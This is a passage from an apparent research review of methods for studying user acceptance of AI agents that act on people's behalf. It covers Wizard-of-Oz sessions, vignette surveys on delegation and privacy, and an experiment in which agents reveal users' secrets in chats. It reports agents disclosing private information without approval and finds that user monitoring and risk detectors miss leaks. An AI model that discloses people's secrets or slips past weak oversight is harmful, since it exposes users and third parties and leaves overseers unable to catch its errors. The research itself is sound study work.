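Researchers can also stage a situation so that participants experience it themselves instead of judging someone else's from a storyboard. *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (2019) used user enactments, in which participants interact with simulated agents in staged scenes. These agents could move their "social presence" from one robot body to another. Participants were generally comfortable with this but had concerns when a task required expertise or concentration.

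In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays software that participants believe is working by itself. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, ran one at Apple with 20 employees to study agents that operate ordinary websites and programs by clicking and typing as a person would. Participants typed requests into a chat window and watched what appeared to be the agent carry them out on a web page, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. Participants could press a button to interrupt, and the researchers told them the truth at the end of the session.

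Half the participants booked a holiday rental and half shopped online. Each had six tasks, which the researchers designed to go well or badly in particular ways. In the rental version, a request for a trip to Springfield was ambiguous because there are several Springfields. A search for a waterfront home under $500 a night sent the agent into a loop. Another booking seemed to go smoothly, but the agent had chosen the wrong dates. Of the remaining tasks, one went as planned, one involved a payment and one involved contacting somebody.

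Participants agreed most on irreversible actions. They wanted the agent to ask before a purchase they could not cancel, and one found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to start a voice call to a customer representative. They were less strict about small sums. One expected people to let an agent pay for pizza once it had worked a few times. Another wanted the agent to do everything except the last click, including logging in and adding a payment method.

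Participants disagreed about whether the agent should make assumptions without telling the user. One compared the agent to a personal assistant, who would know which city the user meant. Another objected that if the agent chose between two similar products, the user might never learn that the other existed. A third accepted guesses when the possible results were similar. These answers are more useful to a designer than a general preference for control, because they relate the need to ask the user to how much a wrong guess would matter and how likely the user is to notice it.

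The study also exposed a weakness in a common form of oversight, which relies on users to watch an agent and interrupt it. Participants liked seeing the agent's every move on the screen, and many used the interrupt button. But they said they would be unlikely to watch so closely in real life, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. One called the button "definitely not enough" for a user who is looking elsewhere. A study that counted interruptions in the laboratory could therefore overestimate how well the button protects people.

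A human wizard is still useful now that real agents can do these tasks, because the researcher can make the same mistake at the same point for every participant. A real agent might never choose the wrong dates during the study. But a wizard who follows a plan makes only the mistakes that somebody thought of. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizards had more freedom. They typed messages that a synthetic voice read to designers at work, and watched for moments when the designers hesitated. This freedom lets researchers follow up on unexpected events, but it also gives participants different experiences, so some of the differences in their reactions may come from the wizard.

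Cheng and colleagues sorted 612 quotations from the sessions into 21 categories they had already developed from existing agents and interviews with practitioners, and needed no new ones. This is limited evidence that the categories are complete, because a coder who starts with 21 categories will tend to find a place for most remarks. All 21 concern the user's experience, so Ben's wish for Ana to read his message has no obvious place among them. The participants were also colleagues at a technology company, which may have made them more comfortable with the software and more inclined to give answers the researchers would welcome.

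In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) used the same categories to build AgentUXlab, which lets developers design different ways for an agent to interact with its user and run them on a website. Such a tool makes it easier to replace the wizard, the person who plays the agent in a study, with working software.

### Does a more vivid scene change the answer?

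Staging a scene costs more than writing a vignette, a short written case that participants judge, but researchers in medical ethics have argued that it can be worth the expense. In *Design Bioethics*, Pavarini, McMillan and colleagues (2021) use the term "design bioethics" for designing tools, such as digital games, to study ethical questions. A vignette usually presents a single fixed dilemma, often about somebody else. In a game, players' choices can change what happens next, so they have a stake in the outcome and face the consequences of their earlier decisions. If moral choices depend on context, a richer context should bring out choices closer to the ones people would make in real life.

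Pavarini and colleagues themselves raise several objections. One commercial game asks players whether to kill a talking tree that begs to die, and it is unclear how far their answers apply to real patients. A player who misunderstands the facts has no interviewer to correct the mistake. The details that make a story vivid can also push players towards one answer. They suggest asking people to think aloud during pilot tests and varying the details at random.

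In *Testing Design Bioethics Methods* (2022), Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues tested part of the argument on 301 British adolescents. The subject was the use of digital traces, such as online activity, to predict people's risk of mental health problems. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a game called *Tracing Tomorrow* or to a vignette survey with equivalent questions and answers in the same order. In one dilemma, participants decided whether to tell their parents or friends about a risk assessment. Afterwards, participants compared the experience with surveys they had taken before.

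Players felt much more present in the game's world than survey participants felt in the vignettes (by 0.94 standard deviations). They also enjoyed the task more (by 0.66), reported more insight into the ethical issues (by 0.40), were more absorbed, and were more likely to lose track of time. The groups did not differ significantly in curiosity, motivation to learn more, or how far they thought their answers reflected what they would really do.

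Lyreskog and colleagues do not report whether the two groups made different moral choices. This result matters most for choosing a method, and the matched questions should have made the comparison feasible. *Tracing Tomorrow*, by Pavarini, Lyreskog and colleagues, examines the preferences that young people expressed in the game, which is a separate question. The finding that players felt they were answering as themselves does not show whether the groups' choices differed either, and people can feel this way about answers they would not act on.

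Even the game's advantage in engagement is less certain than random assignment would normally make it. Of the 554 people who began the study, 103 remained in the game group and 198 in the survey group. Players had to open the game in a new browser tab and then return to the questionnaire, and the researchers excluded the many who did not. If the groups started out about equal in size, the analysis kept roughly 37% of the players and 71% of the survey group. The remaining players may have been unusually patient or interested, which would raise the game's scores.

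A team studying Ana's agent therefore has some reason to expect a working simulation to hold people's attention better than a written case, but no evidence from this experiment that people would judge the agent differently. A simulation is easier to justify if the team wants to know whether people notice a problem without help, because a written case has to mention the wrong dates for anyone to judge them.

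### How many people it takes to hear of an issue

Most of these studies are small, and some simple arithmetic shows what they can miss. Suppose that a share *p* of people would raise a certain issue if they took part. Each participant then has a probability of 1 − *p* of not raising it. If participants respond independently, the probability that none of *n* participants raises it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one does is

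1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In a study with ten participants, like the camera study, the chance that at least one of them raises an issue that 10% of people would raise is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For an issue that 5% would raise, the chance is about 40%, so a study of that size would probably miss it. The table gives the probability for other numbers of participants.

| Participants | 20% would raise it | 10% would | 5% would | 1% would |
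|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 87% | 61% | 37% | 9% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 16 | 97% | 81% | 56% | 15% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 45% |

A study's chance of revealing an objection depends on how many people saw the relevant material, which can be far fewer than took part. Chang and colleagues' nine pairs saw an average of 3.5 storyboards each, or about 31 viewings in all. The study's summary lists eleven sample agent behaviours. If each had its own storyboard and all were shown equally often, about three pairs would have seen each one. An objection that one pair in ten would raise would then have had only a 27% chance of coming up. Luria and colleagues interviewed 54 people in 18 family groups. Family members heard one another's answers, so the study did not have 54 independent chances to reveal an objection.

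The share *p* also depends on the method, so a better prompt can help more than a larger sample. This is the best argument for showing participants a concrete breach. Suppose, with invented percentages, that 5% of sellers would mention reputation when asked a general question, but 30% would after reading a transcript in which the agent is rude. Ten interviews with the transcript would then have a 97% chance of at least one seller mentioning reputation. Researchers would need about 70 interviews to have the same chance with the general question.

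Small samples are much worse at showing how common an issue is. Two of the ten participants in the camera study worried that buyers would exploit a bot that disclosed it was a bot. The participants all worked for one technology company and had all had a bad experience of trading online, so they were not a random sample of sellers. Even if they had been, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 56%, and if none of the ten had mentioned the worry, as many as a quarter of sellers could still have shared it.

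One clear remark is enough to show that somebody has a concern, and a designer can consider the reason behind it without knowing how many people share it. Researchers would need a large scenario survey to learn how many sellers worry about what a bot tells buyers about their time.

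## What people say they would delegate and accept

Scenario surveys measure stated acceptance, which is what people say they would want or permit an agent to do, based only on a description and without having to live with the agent afterwards.

Surveys often merge three questions: whether people would use an agent to answer their messages, whether they would accept a reply from one, and whether they would accept one passing on information about them. Suppose Ana's agent tells Ben that Ana is spending Thursday with her sister, who has just left her husband. Researchers could ask Ana about using the agent, Ben about receiving its reply, and the sister about the agent sharing her news, even though she neither sent nor received the message. The same person may be in each of these positions at different times, and may never find out that an agent shared information about them.

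### Forty-five tasks in nine parts of life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 short task descriptions, five in each of nine domains, and each respondent rated one randomly chosen task per domain. The main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, scored from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

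| Domain | Average (0–4) | Some of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, tracking lost baggage |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translation, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, coding |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling subscriptions, budgeting |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants, claiming expenses |
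| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, managing medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, editing videos |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling, finding ways to cope with stress |

Each person rated all nine tasks, a design called repeated measures. If one group had rated only travel and another only mental health, travel could have scored higher just because its group contained more enthusiasts. Since everyone rated both, enthusiasts raised both averages instead of one. The drawback is that 2,601 ratings from 289 people carry less information than ratings from 2,601 people, because someone wary of one task tends to be wary of others. Wheeler and colleagues used a regression method that accounts for this, but they could not remove the effect of order. Everyone started with household tasks and reached personal finance last, after about 20 questions on each of the eight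 earlier tasks, when some people were probably tired.

People disagreed more than the averages suggest. In personal finance, 17% of answers were "the entire amount" and nearly 19% were "none", so a designer who aimed for the middle would disappoint both groups. The "communication" domain is also broader than its name suggests. It included translation, summarising meetings and dealing with customer service, and only drafting messages resembles answering Ben. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, too few to compare tasks reliably. The high score for communication is therefore weak evidence that people want software to write to their friends.

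The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. The ranking of domains may well hold for other people, but the averages are probably too high for the general public.

### What goes with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues then examined which characteristics of people and tasks were associated with wanting more automation. Each coefficient below is the difference in the 0–4 answer associated with a one-point difference in the predictor, holding everything else in the model constant. For earlier AI use, it is the difference between people who had used AI for that task and people who had not.

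| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to do the task | 0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a human-AI team | 0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for this task before | 0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expecting to save money | 0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Privacy concern | 0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

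The two largest coefficients are less informative than they look. Someone who wants an AI to do a whole task will naturally say that it should take the lead, so the second predictor measures nearly the same thing as the main question. The trust coefficient is also hard to interpret, because the survey can't show whether trust makes people want automation or whether people who like the idea report more trust.

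The result on fulfilment is smaller, a drop of about 0.3 points from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". A more accurate agent would not remove this worry, because people would lose fulfilment by no longer doing the activity themselves. Ana might trust an agent completely to write to Ben and still want to write to him herself.

Respondents also rated how much each task affects people they care about. These ratings made no detectable difference to how much automation they wanted (−0.019), which is one reason not to treat users' answers as a substitute for asking the people affected.

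Wheeler and colleagues could classify 2,156 open answers about how the AI should do a task. Respondents asked for help or support in two-thirds of them, asked the AI to carry out the task in about half, and asked for both in a quarter. The researchers conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted the agent to find free times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet respondents explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers. They may take their final say for granted, so the low figure doesn't show indifference, but it gives little support to the claim that people often ask for it. In Cheng and colleagues' staged study, employees watched an agent about to spend money and agreed much more clearly that it should check with them first.

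### Does privacy matter, then?

Privacy concern had almost no independent association with the wish for automation. The interval is narrow, and even at its lower end, going from no concern to extreme concern would correspond to a drop of only about 0.14 points in the wish for automation on the 0–4 scale. The averages suggest something similar, since creative work had one of the lowest levels of privacy concern and still ranked second to last for automation.

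"Independent" here means after adjusting for trust and for differences between domains, and both adjustments could have hidden part of any effect of privacy. Suppose Ana fears that an agent will reveal her clinic appointment, so she trusts it less and wants it to do less. Privacy is the reason for her reluctance, but the model would count this as an effect of trust. Adjusting for domain could also matter because privacy concern was highest in mental health and personal finance. Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether the effect of privacy differs between domains, so privacy could have a strong effect in mental health and none for recipes.

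The privacy questions covered data going to third parties and the AI inferring sensitive information about the user. They didn't cover what an agent tells a friend in a message, which is what Ana is worried about.

People can also accept things they dislike about a service. Among respondents willing to pay something for a one-off service, each additional point of privacy concern was associated with offering roughly 8% more. Perhaps the tasks that expose the most about people are also the ones they most need help with. The result gives companies little reason to expect that privacy worries alone will keep customers away, but it doesn't show that customers don't mind.

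### Workers rate their own tasks

People can judge a task better if they do it for a living. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, using 844 computer-based tasks from a US Department of Labor database. Workers rated only tasks from their own occupation that they said they knew. They first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and they considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs before saying how much they wanted an AI to do it. These steps should make their hypothetical answers more careful.

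Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above the middle of the five-point scale for 46.1% of the tasks, but it reached "a lot" for only 7.1%. In arts, design and media, just 17.1% of tasks scored above the middle. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of tasks where they feared losing their jobs (−0.22).

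Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI specialists rate how much human involvement each task needed. Workers and specialists agreed on 26.9% of tasks. Workers gave the higher rating on 47.5%, which Shao and colleagues interpret to mean that workers want more human agency than the technology requires. On the remaining quarter or so, workers gave the lower rating.

The wording of the question makes this interpretation doubtful. The researchers asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and a worker could think an agent needs constant help while wishing that it didn't. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about how good the software is. Wheeler and colleagues asked nearly the same question and found that the answers had no independent association with how much automation people wanted. The specialists agreed with one another only moderately,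 and they were judging the agents of early 2025, so their judgments became outdated quickly.

One task in the survey is analysing credit data to judge the risk of lending someone money. Credit analysts can say whether an agent should take over this work, but the applicants whose finances the agent would examine were not surveyed.

### Sender, recipient and subject

People asked outright how much a detail matters may give the answer that sounds best. In a factorial vignette study, researchers vary the details of a short case and infer from people's judgements how much each detail counts. In *Costly mistakes*, for example, recruiters rated invented job applicants whose résumés contained no spelling errors, two or five, while other characteristics also varied. The researchers could then infer how much spelling counted from the ratings, without asking the recruiters directly. "Factorial" means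 that researchers combine the varied features, or factors, so that they can estimate the effect of each and see whether one changes the effect of another.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *It's My Agent, Not Me* to study how people judge the sharing of private information. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of partner violence. The study varied the participant's role and whether a person or that person's AI assistant sent the message. These two factors gave six versions of the question, and each participant answered only one version throughout.

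| Participant's role | A person sends the message | An AI assistant sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Would you be comfortable sharing this? | Would you be comfortable if your assistant automatically shared this for you? |
| Recipient | Would you be comfortable if your friend told you this? | Would you be comfortable if your friend's assistant automatically told you this? |
| Subject (Emily) | Would you be comfortable if your friend shared this about you? | Would you be comfortable if your friend's assistant automatically shared this about you? |

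In the study, 169 US adults each judged about ten of 60 scenarios. For each scenario, they said yes or no to nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. The least revealing version about Emily was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one gave her name, the park where she jogs, the organisation whose meeting she attended and her first therapy session. This produced 1,650 sets of nine answers, each showing what one person would accept in one scenario.

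Averaged over all nine versions, whether a person or an AI sent the message made no significant difference. But participants objected more strongly to identifying details when an AI sent them, whether senders shared their own information or somebody else's.

When the message was about a third person, recipients were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to accept versions with the person's name if an AI sent them, but 14 to 16 points more likely to accept the more detailed versions that left out anything identifying. If Guo and colleagues had asked recipients only whether an AI may pass on news about a friend, these shifts could have cancelled out, and they might have reported that delegation makes no difference. When the message was about the sender, recipients were 28 to 30 points less likely to accept the named versions if an AI sent them.

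Participants in the role of subject did not change their answers significantly when an AI took over. One explanation is that people whose secrets get out mind the disclosure itself and care less about who or what made it. If so, Ana's sister would be no happier if Ana had typed the message herself, and the remedy is to leave the marriage out. The study does not establish this, since it could have missed a small effect on subjects. The comparisons by role were also exploratory, because the researchers made them after testing their original hypotheses.

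Answers varied a great deal between participants. On average, two people with the same scenario, role and sender agreed on 59% of the nine versions, compared with 50% if they had answered by coin toss. A rule based on the average participant would therefore often be wrong about a particular recipient or subject.

The question in the AI condition described the assistant as sharing the information "automatically", so the comparison between person and AI cannot separate the effect of software writing the message from the effect of nobody checking it. This matters for design because participants might have accepted an AI message that the sender had approved. The researchers also highlighted the details and identifiers in each message and told participants to judge by them, which probably made people notice names more than they would on a phone. They chose only scenarios that break common privacy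 norms, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary messages, such as dinner invitations.

### Sending an agent and answering one

Guo and colleagues gave each participant one role, so they could not see whether the same person judges differently as a sender and as a recipient. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using survey answers from 2,617 active users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, who saw mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them. The platform collected the answers in November and December 2025, mostly in Russian. One question was about how users would feel if the agent talked with a potential partner while they were away, and another was about how they would feel if someone else's agent responded to them.

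Nearly 41% of respondents were more favourable to sending an agent than to engaging with one, and only 2.1% were more favourable to engaging than to sending. Another 36% rejected both.

To measure the gap, Leshchikova and colleagues fitted a graded response model, which treats each answer as an imperfect sign of an underlying willingness. The probability that person *i* gives answer *k* or a more favourable one to question *j* is

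Pr(*Y*ᵢⱼ ≥ *k*) = σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼₖ)).

Here *θ*ᵢ is the person's willingness, *b*ⱼₖ is the threshold at which the probability reaches one half, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates willing people from unwilling ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. Willingness is measured in standard deviations from an average of 0. The threshold for at least "I might try it" was −0.38 for sending an agent, and for at least "I might engage" it was 0.32 for answering one, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). Given the estimated values of *a*ⱼ, a person of average willingness has an 83% chance of at least considering sending an agent but only a 29% chance of at least considering answering one.

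The researchers also grouped respondents by their patterns of answers. In one group, about 26% of the sample, 98% wanted to try the agent or said they might, but only 10% would fully engage with an agent that contacted them. Many of the others in this group may have chosen "might engage", so it would be wrong to say that a quarter of users would refuse the kind of agent they want to send.

Leshchikova and colleagues then asked what would happen if the platform paired users at random. For each respondent, the model gives a probability of sending an agent and a probability of engaging with one. A pairing has a direction, since Ana's agent writing to Ben is different from Ben's writing to Ana. If the sender's and the recipient's choices are independent, the share of pairings that work is

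average probability of sending × average probability of engaging.

If only the most favourable answers count, the averages are 0.38 and 0.116, and their product is about 4.4%. If "might" also gets half credit, the averages rise to 0.50 and 0.256, and their product to 12.8%. The estimate that between 4% and 13% of pairings work comes from these two products.

The other 87% to 96% of pairings are not necessarily failures for agents, because in many of them nobody sends an agent, and the two people can still write to each other. Recipients engage with 12% to 26% of the contacts that agents do make, which is a better measure of how welcome the agents would be. On the strict count, the figure is 8.4% when men's agents contact women and 13.4% when women's agents contact men. Real users also choose whom to contact, so results from random pairing should be read as a baseline rather than a forecast.

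The wording may account for part of the gap between sending and answering. "I want to try it" commits a person to less than "I would engage in a conversation with the agent". The question about answering also offered two ways to refuse, including "That's weird, I only want to chat with a real person", while the question about sending offered one. Leshchikova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the role from that of the wording, and they propose an experiment that varies the role and keeps the wording fixed. Wording alone is unlikely to explain an imbalance of 41% to 2%, but the figure of 0.7 is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

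The platform designed these surveys for product research. The companion data paper, *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026), discloses that two of its four authors helped to design and run them as platform employees. The two university authors carried out the analysis and decided to publish independently. A company that hopes to sell dating agents gains little from a finding that recipients don't want them, so the obvious bias would run against the main result. But the company chose the questions, and it recruited people through a prompt in its app, which would not reach anyone who had already left. The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the calculations.

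A second survey on the platform, in spring 2026, covered milder uses of AI. About 79% of those who gave a rating were interested in AI summaries of profiles, and 62% in suggestions for what to write to a match. Users seem to welcome AI less the more directly it is involved in their conversations, although different people answered the two surveys.

### Do hypothetical answers predict anything?

All these results come from people imagining an agent, so they may be affected by hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. This bias may explain why one respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' data offered $200,000 for a single automated task, since nobody was going to collect the money.

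*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compared what people said they would do with what the same people later did. In 2022, 1,000 Hungarians read descriptions of imaginary studies and rated how likely they would be to donate their social media data. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to a real study of this kind. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62% consented and 21% donated. The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in what people did.

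In the Hungarian study, attitudes were more closely linked to what people said, and demographic characteristics to what they did. This counts against a defence sometimes made of vignettes, that the level of willingness may be wrong but the reasons behind it are right. It is also awkward for Wheeler and colleagues, whose main predictors are attitudes that people reported in the same sitting as their preferences. However, Kmetty and Stefkovics cite mixed evidence from other studies, with vignettes matching behaviour well in some but not in others.

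Data donation may also be a harsh test, because participants had to download their files from Facebook and Google and upload them again, and 24% of the eligible group dropped out at that step. Using an agent often takes less effort than doing the task, so people might delegate more than they say they would. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in a sample from the winter of 2024–25. They interpret this as unmet demand that usage records don't show, but it could equally mean that the workers' answers did not predict use. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because some occupations employ far more people than others and a chatbot is not an agent.

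People can misjudge an agent even when they act on their stated preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between an AI that worked from their written instructions and one that worked from data on their choices. About 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. Wheeler and colleagues' results suggest that acceptance depends heavily on trust. If so, people may accept or reject an agent because of mistaken beliefs about it.

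Hypothetical questions are useful because some situations can't be observed. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* makes the general point that vignettes can elicit people's judgements about things that do not yet exist for them. Other situations are too harmful to stage. No ethics committee would let researchers have an agent reveal a real survivor's therapy sessions to see how she reacts. But people's answers are less informed when the situation is new to them.

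The comparisons within these surveys deserve more confidence than the absolute levels. If respondents exaggerate their enthusiasm for agents in general, the reported share who would send one is too high, but the share who would answer one should be too high as well, so the gap between the two may still be accurate. The gap could mislead if people exaggerate more in one role than in the other. For example, someone who says they would never talk to an agent might reply to a charming message from one.

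The objection is strongest for questions about use, because researchers can give people a working agent, vary how personalised and autonomous it is, and observe what they delegate to it. It is weaker for recipients, since Ben may answer an agent only because he thinks he is writing to Ana, in which case his reply is poor evidence of what he accepts. For subjects, there may be no behaviour to observe. If Ana's sister never learns that an agent told Ben about her marriage, she can't refuse, complain or leave, so researchers have to ask her whether she would object.

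## Experiments in which people use an agent

When people can use a working agent, researchers can observe their behaviour as well as ask about it. Researchers can also build versions of the agent that differ in one feature and randomly assign participants to them. This can show whether the feature causes or eases a conflict, whereas an interview can show only that people mention the conflict.

### What random assignment adds

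*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they oversee agents, and 25.2% of respondents said that their attention was limited or had declined over time. A survey can't show whether the number of approval requests caused this, because people who get many requests may also be heavy users who have learned when they can safely look away.

Suppose a researcher instead randomly assigns 200 people to use either an agent that asks before every message or one that asks only about doubtful messages. Heavy users, worriers and experts will end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The difference between the groups' average attention is then an estimate of the effect of the extra requests, and a statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Participants don't have to know why they reacted as they did, but researchers still have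 to think of the issue before they can design an experiment to test it.

### A group chat with real secrets

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment on the conflict Ana faces between having a well-informed agent and keeping her privacy. In it, 450 people in the United States each had an agent speak for them in a text chat with two others.

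Participants first supplied real information about themselves. Some were preparing for a weekly meeting with two colleagues. They listed their recent and planned work and three things they would not want colleagues to know, such as a therapist's appointment or trouble covering expenses. Others were preparing to discuss a family trip with an aunt and a cousin, and listed three things to keep from relatives. The researchers turned the answers into mock notes and calendar entries, like those an agent might read in a connected app.

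Scripted software played the colleagues and relatives, and some of its lines gave the agent a chance to reveal a secret. One colleague asked whether anyone had difficulties to share, and later proposed a workshop for the next day, when the calendar might show a private appointment. The agent had instructions to use related information from the user's profile but none to keep anything private. The agent wrote five messages for each participant.

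The researchers varied what the agent knew: everything, only the details that the participant had not marked as private, or nothing. They also varied how often it consulted the participant:

- The always-ask agent showed the participant every message to edit or approve.
- The risk-based agent sent messages by itself, but waited for approval when a second language model detected sensitive information.
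- The never-ask agent sent everything while the participant watched.

The experiment had nine conditions with 50 people in each. Afterwards, participants rated their privacy concern, their trust in the agent and their willingness to use it again, all on seven-point scales.

### An effect that depends on what the agent knows

The risk-based agent lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 compared with the always-ask agent. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 0.11 to 1.48 for the fall in concern and 0.05 to 0.93 for the rise in trust, so both effects could be slight or substantial. The study detected no difference between the never-ask and always-ask agents on either measure.

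These figures apply only to agents that knew everything. The reason lies in the regression model, which looks like this when reduced to two agents and two amounts of knowledge:

concern = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*N* + *b*₃*RN*

*R* is 1 for the risk-based agent and 0 for the always-ask agent. *N* is 1 if the agent knew nothing about the user and 0 if it knew everything. The coefficient *b*₁ (−0.79) is the effect of switching from the always-ask agent to the risk-based one when the agent knew everything about the user. The coefficient *b*₂ (−2.07) is the effect of withholding all personal information from an always-ask agent. The coefficient *b*₃ (1.82) is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one feature changes with the other. When the agent knew nothing, switching to the risk-based version raised people's concern by *b*₁ + *b*₃, or 1.03.

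The full set of coefficients gives the following levels of privacy concern, relative to an always-ask agent that knew everything:

| What the agent knew | Always asks | Asks when it detects a risk | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| Only non-private details | −1.39 | −1.45 | −1.75 |
| Nothing | −2.07 | −1.04 | −1.44 |

A main effect is the effect of one feature averaged over all levels of the other. Switching from the always-ask to the risk-based agent raises concern by about 0.06 points and trust by about 0.05, averaged over the three rows. Both changes are practically zero. Zhang and colleagues list −0.79 among their main effects, but a designer who applied it to every agent would be misled.

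Zhang and colleagues interpret the interaction to mean that risk-based asking softens the effect of personalisation. With the always-ask agent, people were 2.07 points more concerned if it had all the personal information than if it had none. With the risk-based agent, this gap was 0.24. But more than half of the reduction came from greater concern about the agent that had no personal information. The risk-based version of that agent had no secrets to detect, and the researchers counted no false alarms in its condition, so it apparently sent every message without asking. (The paper also says that every user of a risk-based agent received at least one request, which is hard to reconcile with that count.) Participants who had heard that the agent would consult them about risks may have been unsettled if it never did.

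The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that an agent with access to people's secrets reassures them more by asking at risky moments than by asking every time. Withholding the secrets from the agent that always asked reassured them even more, by 1.39 points, but people would have to mark in advance what is private.

### Why fewer questions might reassure people

Zhang and colleagues think that the risk-based agent reassured people by making them feel more in control. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a feature's effect passes through an intermediate variable. When the agent had full information, the risk-based version raised perceived control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Each additional point of perceived control was associated with 0.48 points less privacy concern and 0.42 points more trust. Multiplying these by the 0.48-point rise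 in control gives estimated effects through perceived control of −0.23 points on privacy concern (95% interval −0.46 to −0.01) and 0.20 points on trust (0.01 to 0.39).

The experiment randomly assigned people to agents, but it did not randomly assign their sense of control. People reported their sense of control and their privacy concern in the same questionnaire, so someone who liked the agent for another reason could have answered both more favourably. To test directly whether a sense of control affects privacy concern, researchers would have to change that sense without changing anything else about the agent.

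The paper also states that the risk-based agent influenced the outcomes "exclusively through improving perceived control", but its own estimates don't support this. The direct effect on privacy concern, the part that passed through none of the measured mediators, was −0.65. That is nearly three times the size of the effect through perceived control, although its interval just includes zero (−1.32 to 0.02). When the researchers left out participants who had experienced a detection error, the direct effect grew to −1.19 and its interval no longer included zero. Perceived control may explain part of the agent's influence, but other factors probably contribute too.

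### Feeling in control and catching the leak

Perceived control is how much control users feel they have. Oversight is effective if users find and correct problems when they check the agent's work. An agent can increase perceived control without making oversight more effective, and this would look like a success in a study that measures only perceived control.

Zhang and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they thought the agent's responses had contained any sensitive information. The answers are evidence about oversight only for the 150 people whose agents had access to all their information, because the researchers confirmed that each of these agents had included at least one of its user's secrets in a message.

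| Users of agents that knew everything | Always asks | Asks when it detects a risk | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reported sensitive information | 31 | 34 | 29 |
| Reported it and removed at least one item | 30 | 28 | Not possible |
| Had at least one leak that the detector missed | 15 | 21 | 20 |

The paper gives the second row as 62%, 68% and 58%, and concludes that the risk-based agent helped users identify leaks. But the gap between 68% and 62% is only three people. Its standard error is

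√(0.68 × 0.32/50 + 0.62 × 0.38/50) ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −13 to +25 points, and the paper's own mediation model gives nearly the same range. Researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. This experiment can't show whether the risk-based agent made people better or worse at noticing leaks.

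Answering yes is also easier than identifying a leak, because a participant could suspect a leak without knowing which message contained it. More users of the always-ask agent both reported sensitive information and removed some, but the difference was two people, which is no stronger evidence than a difference of three.

The detector's misses are a greater concern. Users in the always-ask group could still catch a leak that the detector missed, because every message waited for their approval. The risk-based agent sent such messages without asking, which happened to 21 of its 50 users. The researchers had also replaced 11 participants for whom the detector missed leaks and never gave a correct warning, so it might do worse in ordinary use. All three groups received the same kind of warning when the detector found something, yet 56 of the 150 participants said afterwards that there had been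 nothing sensitive.

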